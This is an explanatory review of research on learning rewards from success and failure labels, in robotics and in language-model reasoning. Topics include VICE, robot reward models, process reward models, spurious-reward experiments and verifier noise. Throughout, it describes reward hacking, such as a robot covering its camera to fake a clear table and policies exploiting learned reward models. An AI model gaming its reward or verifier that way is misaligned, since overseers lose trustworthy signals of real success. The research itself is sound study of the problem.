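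Asking a person to choose between candidate goals can't identify the intended goal if it isn't among them. If the table-clearing robot asked its owner to choose between an empty table and a sensor that reads "empty", the owner would choose the empty table, and the robot could still sweep the dishes onto the floor.

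## Experiments that learn a reward model from successes and failures

A learner can fit a reward model directly to labelled outcomes instead of choosing from a list of candidate goals. The simplest kind is a classifier. For the table-clearing robot, the owner photographs the kitchen at the end of a few hundred evenings and labels each photo a success or a failure. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and for any new photo $s$ it outputs a probability $p(s)$ that the photo shows a success. The robot then trains by reinforcement learning with $p(s)$ or $\log p(s)$ as its reward. Nobody has to write a rule for what a clear table looks like, and the robot gets a graded score instead of a pass or a fail.

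A classifier can be accurate on the outcomes that someone collected and still be a bad reward, because the policy reaches states unlike any in the photos, where no label has corrected the classifier's scores. Suppose it wrongly gives a top score to one unfamiliar state in a thousand. A test on random states would put its accuracy at 99.9%. But a robot that tries 10,000 different states will come across about ten of the errors, and reinforcement learning then makes the robot visit the highest-scoring states more often. One of them might be the dark image that the camera records when a napkin covers it.

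### The policy's own states as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with a method called VICE. The user supplies only examples of success. The policy acts for a while, and the classifier learns to tell the success examples from the states the policy has just visited, which all count as negatives. The policy then trains on the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats. If the robot finds the napkin trick, photos of napkins become negatives in the next round and their score falls.

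The researchers compared VICE with a classifier whose negatives came from a policy that acts at random, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true success signal. The simulated tasks were to steer a point through a maze, to walk a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 metres away, and to push an object into place with a robot arm. These are the average final distances from the goal:

| Task | Classifier with fixed negatives | VICE | True success signal |
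|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The fixed classifier barely got the ant closer to its goal, and in another version of the experiment the ant finished 3.93 away, further than where it started. An ant that had found states with undeserved high scores would behave like this, but so would one whose classifier gave no useful guidance between the start and the goal. VICE also beat the true signal on two of the three tasks. The true signal was 0 everywhere outside the goal region, so an ant that never got there learned nothing from it, while the classifier's score could rise along the way. (There were only five runs per task, and the ant's results varied a lot.)

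Counting everything the policy does as a negative is plainly wrong once the policy starts to succeed. The classifier then sees the same clear table among the positives and among the negatives. If it trains on equal numbers of both, its best possible output for a state is

$$D(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_\pi(s)}$$

where $p_E(s)$ is how common the state is among the success examples and $p_\pi(s)$ is how common it is among the states that the policy visits. For the kitchen robot, this might give:

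| State | Share of the success examples | Share of the policy's states | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear table, early in training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| The same, once the robot often succeeds | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Napkin over the camera | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Clear table, with the dishes in a new second dishwasher | 0% | 10% | 0 |

The score of a genuine success falls from 0.99 to 0.50, but the examples keep it well above the score of the napkin. VICE also corrects for part of the fall. It builds the classifier from a success model $p_\theta$ and the policy's own probability $\pi$ of taking the action, as $D = p_\theta/(p_\theta + \pi)$. If $p_\theta$ is 0.2 and $\pi$ rises from 0.02 to 0.2, then $D$ drops from 0.91 to 0.50 although the success model hasn't changed. The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. VICE protects the learner from false successes, but it also rejects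 true ones that look new. The second dishwasher is as good as the first, but no example shows it, so the classifier treats it like the napkin.

A person can fix this by labelling some of the states the robot reaches. The follow-up paper *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) adds requests for these labels to VICE. It also drops the requirement that each success example include the robot's action as well as the state, which is unnatural for a user who only has a photo of a clear table.

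A success classifier doesn't specify when success should happen. If $\log p(s)$ is the reward at every step, the agent loses reward for each step it spends away from the goal. Fu and colleagues also propose maximising the chance of succeeding at least once, which is $p + (1-p)q$ if $p$ is the chance of success now and $q$ is the chance of succeeding later. In a test with a simulated runner and hand-written success probabilities, the runner's closest approach to the target was 0.97 under the "at least once" objective and 2.01 under the "at every step" objective. The same success model therefore produced different behaviour, and only the user can say which was intended.

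In 2021 Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov removed the separate reward model altogether, in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. Their classifier $C$ predicts whether taking an action will lead to success later on. This *recursive classification* gives success examples the label 1, and labels every other step using the classifier's own output $C'$ for the step after it:

$$\text{label} = \frac{\gamma w}{1 + \gamma w}, \qquad w = \frac{C'}{1 - C'}$$

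With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C' = 0.8$, $w$ is 4 and the label is 0.78, so a step that leads to a promising state counts as nearly a success. Repeated over many steps, this carries the influence of the success examples back to the start of the task, and the policy picks actions with a high $C$. On simulated robot tasks, the method did better than several methods that learn an explicit reward. Steps toward a kind of success that appears in the examples no longer count as plain negatives, but the method still has no way to raise the score of a kind of success that is missing from them.

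### What failures add

VICE's negative examples are whatever the policy did. Real failures can be more informative, because they show which features of a success don't matter. Suppose the kitchen radio was on during every successful evening. A learner that sees only those evenings might conclude that the radio is part of the goal. But if the radio was also on when the robot dropped the plates, it doesn't explain the successes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) builds on this idea. Its method looks for a reward function whose best policy resembles the successful demonstrations and differs as much as possible from the failed ones. On simulated data and data from a real robot, the method learned faster and generalised better than a standard method that uses only successes, especially when there were few successes.

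A failed episode can also contain many good actions. If the robot loads nineteen plates and drops the twentieth, a learner that avoids everything in that episode will avoid loading plates. Robot datasets contain few failures, since most come from demonstrations by people or expert policies.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failure examples from videos of successful episodes. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting an apple in a bowl became a robot failing to put a banana there. They also cut videos short to get examples of partial progress. This produced 54,135 extra examples. The method takes little effort, but a relabelled success still shows a smooth, competent movement, so it doesn't look like a failure such as dropping the apple.

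In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how far along a task is, using more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, including actual failures. For expert demonstrations, they assumed steady progress, so the halfway point of a video gets a score of 0.5. Failed attempts can't be scored this simply, because the robot may get close and then knock everything over. Instead, the model learns from failures by picking the success when shown a success and a failure at the same task. Every video has eight frames, to keep the model from learning to judge an episode by its length.

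To find out what the failures contributed, the researchers trained versions of the model on 1,709 successful simulated episodes, with and without 1,929 failed ones, and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen. The versions without failures could still make comparisons, for example between a video and the same video partly rewound. Ranking agreement runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model puts all the episodes in the right order:

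| Training | Ranking agreement | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on successes only | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Comparisons added, still no failures | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Failed episodes added | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The model trained only on successes tracked progress within a successful video very well, with a correlation of 0.96, but it gave failures almost the same final score as successes.

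This difference affects how well a robot learns from the scores. Liang and colleagues trained a robot arm for up to 45 minutes, using their model to set the reward and to determine when each attempt ended. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when they used *RoboReward*'s model. *RoboReward*'s model often gave the maximum score for something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the success rate stayed at 20% with *RoboReward*'s model and reached 70% with Liang and colleagues' model. Each figure is an average over only 20 trials, but the results show a policy exploiting a learned reward on a real robot, even though *RoboReward*'s training data included thousands of videos with the wrong instruction.

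### How accurate a robot's reward model needs to be

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies, using three simulated tasks. They trained several reward models to different levels of accuracy, trained a policy on each, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the model's accuracy and the policy's success. They also found that a learned pass-or-fail reward did clearly worse than a learned progress score, while the simulator's true pass-or-fail signal worked well. So the robot could learn from a binary signal if it was correct, and the learned version did worse because of errors in predicting that signal from video.

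A dataset from November 2026 complicates this picture. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 124,354 simulated episodes, of which 85,969 were failures, and sorted what went wrong into 36 types, such as a failed grasp or a grasp that slipped. They labelled 29,500 of the episodes in detail, with a language model proposing the labels and people checking some of them. Then they trained a reward model to predict progress $\hat A$, final success $\hat T$ and the type of failure. The robot's reward after its $k$-th group of movements is

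$$r_k = (\hat A_k - \hat A_{k-1}) + d_k \hat T_k - p_k - d_k q_k$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the episode and 0 before, $p_k$ is a penalty for errors such as a slip, and $q_k$ is a penalty for conditions that the robot left unmet.

Without discounting, the progress terms cancel, as in potential shaping, leaving only the last progress score minus the first, so a robot can't earn extra reward by undoing its work and redoing it. The penalties don't cancel, so a robot that drops a cup, picks it up and finishes the task gets less reward than one that never dropped it.

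The researchers trained the same starting policy with different rewards and tested each result on 100 fixed scenes in each of five tasks:

| Reward used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| True success signal from the simulator | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| The same, plus penalties for predicted failures | 50.6% |

The reward model without failure types predicted progress and success slightly more accurately than the one with them, but it was no more useful than the simulator's own signal. Knowing how an attempt failed helped more than predicting whether it failed a fraction of a percent more accurately. However, both models were already very accurate on these tasks, and gains in accuracy probably matter more when accuracy is lower, as it was in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

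Zhao and colleagues also ran the publicly available reward models on their test episodes. The larger *RoboReward* model distinguished successes from failures 50.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and Liang and colleagues' model did so 71% of the time. The comparison put the older models at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues' own model had trained on the same tasks and the others' scores had to be converted. Still, calling a reward model "general-purpose" overstates its abilities if it does no better than guessing in an unfamiliar simulator.

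All these models judge what a robot has already done. *FIERCE* (2026) distinguishes this from predicting whether the robot's next action will fail, which requires a model that takes the proposed action as input.

### One label per episode on real robots

According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), most robot learning still relies on a success signal at the end of the episode. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has shown how far that can go. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, started from a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robots attempted tasks such as folding laundry, and people labelled each episode a success or a failure. The reward at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$ follows from the label:

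$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at } t = T \text{, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C & \text{at } t = T \text{, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

with $C$ a large constant. In a successful episode, the sum of the rewards from any moment on is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict this sum from the images and the instruction, using all the episodes so far. The change in its prediction over a stretch of $N$ steps then shows how good the stretch was:

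$$A = -N + V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before})$$

If $V$ goes from −100 to −70 in 10 steps, the robot has done 30 steps' worth of work in 10 and $A$ is 20. If it instead drops the shirt and $V$ falls to −130, $A$ is −40. The value function can turn one label for a whole episode into a score for each part because it was trained on how many other episodes that passed through similar situations tended to end.

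The policy trains on both good and bad stretches of behavior, each with a short text that marks its advantage as positive or negative. After training, the researchers run it with the positive marker. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the researchers mark that person's movements as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It took modest amounts of data. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts with no human corrections increased successes per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled.

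Another test shows how closely the behaviour follows the label. The starting policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up, ran two rounds of 600 attempts, and got a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. The two rounds used no human corrections or new demonstrations. But people had to choose this criterion and judge the attempts by it, and the same procedure would have taught the robot to fold the shirt with the collar down if they had preferred that. The system depends on people to label episodes, step in and reset the scene. It also explores little, so it works best when the starting policy already succeeds some of the time.

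### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Outcome labels are much easier to collect for maths problems, because a program can compare final answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used such labels to train a model that scores solutions. For each new problem, the system sampled many solutions and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the model scored highly. Searching through enough candidates was sufficient to find these errors, even though no policy had been trained on the scores.

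The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many plates there are if two are red and two are blue, and the solution multiplies 2 by 2. The answer is 4, so the solution is labeled correct. With three red plates and two blue ones, multiplying gives 6, and the solution is labeled incorrect. A reward model trained on enough problems can therefore learn from outcomes alone that multiplying is the wrong step, provided the lucky cases are rare.

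This helps to explain a result from Uesato and colleagues' 2022 comparison of outcome and process supervision on grade-school problems. The scores of their outcome-trained reward model agreed better with people's labels for the steps than with the outcome labels it had trained on, so it had partly become a process reward model. It may be easier for a network to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer and check it.

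A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder competition problems. People had labelled about 800,000 individual steps. When each reward model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the process reward model's choice was right 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model's 72.4%. The most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The two reward models had trained on different data, so the paper added the controlled comparison of label types described earlier. The process model's lead also widened as the number of solutions grew, which put more optimization pressure on both models.

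### Step scores from outcomes

Collecting hundreds of thousands of step labels from people is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to compute labels from outcomes. *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues in 2023, estimates each step's Q-value by having a language model finish the solution several times from that step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. A cruder version labels a step good if any continuation reaches the right answer. Either way, a reward model then learns to predict the scores without anyone having to read a solution.

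This estimate measures the chance of reaching a right answer from that point on, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step scores well if the model that finishes the solution tends to notice and repair it, and a correct step scores badly if the rest of the problem is hard. When the chance of finishing correctly is 10%, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the cruder version then marks a correct step as bad. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Alibaba, 2025) reported that reward models trained on such estimates were worse at finding wrong steps than ones trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Keeping only the examples on which the estimates and the judge agreed gave better results.

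*Implicit* process rewards need no continuations at all. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, from 2024, Yuan, Li and colleagues define the reward of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy and $\beta$ sets the scale. They train $\pi_\theta$ so that $r$ is high for answers that passed and low for those that failed. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

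$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's score is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If the trained model instead gives it half the reference model's probability, the score is about $-0.69\beta$. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

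The token scores add up exactly to the total reward because the formula defines them that way, but a flawed step won't necessarily get a low score. If the labels mark lucky answers as correct, those errors carry over to the token scores. In practice, the advantage is that the reward model can keep training on fresh answers as the policy changes, using only the verifier's results. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains its reward model this way. This corrects the reward model in the same kind of way as VICE does, because answers that exploit it appear in its next batch of training data, labelled as failures.

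Neither approach has displaced plain outcome checks. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models for its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them, because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to label automatically, and a learned reward model invites reward hacking. DeepSeek trained R1 with rule-based checks instead. Step scores have since returned, mostly as an addition to a verifier. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, adds them to GRPO, and many of the methods in Zhang's 2026 survey estimate a step's contribution from outcomes. Interest is greatest for agents, which have the longest episodes.

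### Outcomes compared with other feedback

An outcome label is only one thing that a person could supply. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. They computed all the feedback from the true reward:

| Feedback | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Ratings | a score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
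| Comparisons | which of two stretches is better |
| Demonstrations | a stretch of expert behaviour |
| Corrections | an improved version of a given stretch |
| Descriptions | the average reward of a group of similar situations |
| Comparisons of descriptions | which of two such groups is better |

Ratings are the closest to success labels, though a ten-point score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions were generally the best types of feedback, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Added noise also affected descriptions least, and it reduced the accuracy of ratings and comparisons more. But a simulated description gives the learner the average true reward of a group of situations, and few people could state that average for a group defined by a robot's joint angles.

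How closely a learned reward matched the true one was a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it would perform. For a simulated humanoid, some policies came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated weakly with the true reward, while for the ant the correlation was high and the policies were disappointing. This need not contradict Lee and colleagues' 0.83, because they compared models that predicted the same kind of score with different accuracy. The feedback types here lead to different kinds of reward function, which may still favour the same behaviour, as reward functions that differ only by potential shaping do.

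In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked what an expert teacher should show a learner. Their teacher knows the true reward and gives demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops, all without mistakes. An emergency stop resembles a failure signal but comes before the failure. It means that standing still from then on would be better than what the robot was about to do.

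Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions. With five pieces, demonstrations ruled out the most, because one demonstration shows that the action chosen in each state was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can compare any two episodes. Stops ruled out the least in both cases. A stop compares an episode with a frozen version of itself, so it gives no information about features that the episode doesn't contain. If the owner halts the kitchen robot just before it sweeps the plates onto the floor, the robot learns that sweeping them is worse than doing nothing, but it learns nothing about putting them in the dishwasher.

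The researchers tested this on 50 small grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. A program picked the most informative layouts and feedback. Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations all led to a mean regret of zero, meaning that the agent behaved perfectly in every layout. Stops left a mean regret of 0.188, with errors in many layouts. Teaching with stops also took an average of 12 different layouts over ten repetitions, compared with between 5 and 8 for the other types of feedback.

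Stops did better when the feedback came from random queries, and in the lava worlds they beat comparisons. This is because stops cluster at the edge of the lava, which matters most in those worlds, while two randomly chosen episodes rarely differ in whether the agent touches the lava.

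## Experiments that train language models on noisy, wrong or random rewards

When a language model improves after training on a verifier's verdicts, people usually attribute the improvement to the verdicts. An experimenter can test this by deliberately making the verdicts less accurate and measuring how much the model still improves.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this to the extreme. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that specialises in mathematics, with GRPO and a range of increasingly bad rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. After training, it had gained:

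| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 of the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward was unrelated to the question or the answer, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Other reward probabilities also worked, even one in a thousand. Only a probability of zero had no effect, because every advantage is then zero.

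Unlike Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. So Qwen's gains with random and wrong rewards came from something other than the information in those rewards.

Shao and colleagues found that the gain likely came from the model's habit of writing code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%. The researchers produced much of the gain without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of a Llama model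 from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Three explanations for the gain

A preference for code explains what changed, and Shao and colleagues point to *clipping* to explain why random rewards would strengthen that preference. Clipping is a feature of GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. Once the probability has risen past the limit, attempts with a positive advantage stop raising it, but attempts with a negative advantage still lower it. Once it has fallen past the limit, only attempts with a positive advantage still affect it. With random rewards, the increases and decreases cancel on average within the limits, and outside them the probability tends to move back toward its old value.

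But a token that started at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and no probability exceeds 1, so it gets only the upward correction. A token that started at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping can therefore make likely tokens more likely even if the rewards are meaningless. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, in three different ways, code use and accuracy no longer rose as they had before. Some runs without clipping improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

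Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the maximum size of the clipping effect and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's output more predictable, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also got gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggested that the strength of the model explains them, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Shao and colleagues had already rejected a simple version of this idea, because if most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalised ones. A model's strength more easily explains why it loses little from random rewards than why it gains 21 points.

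The remaining explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

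For a test that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random. These *RandomCalculation* problems combine whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes, in up to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward had to give partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, it was

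$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 50 and the model answers 50.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.005, or 0.745. With this reward, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, with small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones, and a reward for being wrong quickly ruined the model.

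Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from contamination rather than the model's strength, since a strong model should have improved on the new problems too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from inside the network. Yan and colleagues found a few middle layers that trigger the recall of memorised answers, and could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests by scaling particular neurons in those layers. On LiveMathBench, spurious training brought only a small gain, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suspect that the model had only learned to present its solutions better.

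A different prompt might have produced part of the gain without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format considerably lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent learning only recovers this loss. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, describes an irrelevant prompt that raises the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before claiming better reasoning, researchers should at least show that the trained model beats a well-prompted version of the original.

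Given these results, a 21-point gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that random rewards teach mathematics. But the results don't show that memorised answers explain the whole gain, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It has no word problems, for example, and a habit that helps with those might not help with a ten-step calculation.

### The same attempts and rewards with two learners

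Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a way to hold almost everything constant except the learner. The developers of OLMo 2 published copies of the model saved at many points during its training. Mao and colleagues took one from the end of pre-training on general text, and another from shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. They had each copy write answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, assigned random rewards, and trained both copies on exactly the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each source of answers:

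| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both learners had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward. Memorised test answers can't account for it either, since the problems were new.

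Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. However, choosing the best of 16 runs by test score does use the correct answers, so the figures for the best runs should be read with caution. The average gains don't have this problem, and they are much smaller.

The prompt also affected the results. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens, but sometimes kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs with the instruction, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve, but the instruction was enough to bring out behaviour that training could strengthen.

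Mao and colleagues use the term *reachability* for how far a model can improve from its current state, given a fixed training budget and limits on the method and the information supplied. For a model $\theta$ and a budget $B$, it is

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score of } \theta \text{ after training by method } \mathcal{A}\big]$$

that is, the highest average score that any permitted method could achieve. Training with random rewards is one such method, so its average result is a lower bound. Current accuracy is a poor guide to reachability. Two OLMo copies that both solved 3.5% of the problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Each verdict carried about the same number of bits for both copies at the start, since this depends on the pass rate.

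Across OLMo's training, Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages:

| Stage | Text seen so far | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | large | 26.8 points |

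Results at the last stage are less consistent than its name suggests. The average gain of 26.8 points comes mostly from four of eight runs. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw so little effect in the finished OLMo 2. Results at the receptive stage are much clearer. The model started with only 2.5% of the problems right, and correct rewards raised this to between 61.5% and 90.5% while random ones did little, so nearly all of the learning at that stage depended on the signal.

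### How so few bits can change a model so much

A pass or fail supplies at most one bit of information, yet a few thousand of them can greatly change a model's results. The random-reward experiments help to explain why. The reward sets only the size and sign of a policy-gradient update, while text the model wrote itself determines the update's direction across all the model's parameters. Even a random reward therefore moves the model towards or away from a complete worked solution, so the size of the change is a poor measure of how much information the reward contained.

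Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small the change can be. Thinking Machines had already matched full training with an add-on of 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues kept the whole of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct frozen and trained 13 numbers, $v_1$ to $v_{13}$, which adjust each weight matrix $W$ in the network:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{13} v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

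The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are random matrices that never change. Changing any one of the 13 numbers alters the entire model a little. GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

The update's 13 numbers take up 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Training used 7,500 problems, with 4 attempts at each in each of three passes. The resulting 90,000 verdicts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, hundreds of times more than the update could hold. 208 bits are too few to contain a course in arithmetic, but enough to select among ways of working that the model already has.

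As with the random rewards, the size of the gain depends on the starting score. Another table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the model before this training, a figure from other researchers, which would leave a gain of only about 4 points. The evidence from harder tests is stronger. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed 13 numbers and to 55.2% when it changed all 7.6 billion parameters, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain. The method worked better on Qwen than on Llama at every size, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

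Supervised training on written solutions got much less out of the same 13 numbers, reaching 83% on GSM8K. A written solution supplies far more bits than a verdict, but many of them concern wording and layout, and the learner has to imitate everything because nothing marks the parts that matter. With verdicts, a turn of phrase that makes no difference to success appears in passing and failing attempts alike, so its effects tend to cancel over many attempts. What remains is related to success. (The written solutions were not the model's own, which may have put supervised training at a disadvantage.)

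A few bits of task-relevant information can be enough if pre-training has already brought the model close to doing the task well, but they could not teach it language from nothing. OLMo's dormant stage shows the same limit. Training with correct rewards produced a gain of 0.4 points after 34 billion tokens of pre-training and 79.5 points after 3,896 billion.

### What an unreliable verifier does to the signal

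Real verifiers are somewhere between a perfect check and a coin toss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe their errors with two rates. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of incorrect attempts that pass, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct attempts that fail. The quality of the verifier is then

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

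For example, suppose a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the gap between these two averages matters, which is $J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.6$. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 1, so the signal is 60% as strong. If the verifier instead passed 40% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, the averages would be 1 and 0.4, and the gap would be the same.

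The theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as $J$ falls, learns nothing at $J = 0$, and gets worse if $J$ is negative, because wrong answers then receive more reward on average than right ones. It assumes that errors are *random*, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Experiments with random errors often agree with this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were reversed, which gives $J = 0$, the model failed to learn.

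But the same value of $J$ can have different consequences. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were wrong, although $J$ was 0.4. On programming problems with $J = 0.3$, a model's final score was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Noise can also do lasting harm if training stops after a fixed number of passes, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The rule also fails in the other direction, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points from coin-toss rewards, for which $J = 0$. The rule describes only the signal, but the result also depends on the learner and how it trains.

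### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The assumption of random errors fails when a verifier consistently mistakes one kind of answer for another. If the table-clearing robot's camera misreads the table at random one evening in ten, the robot can't cause those errors. But it can learn to cause an error by putting a napkin on the camera.

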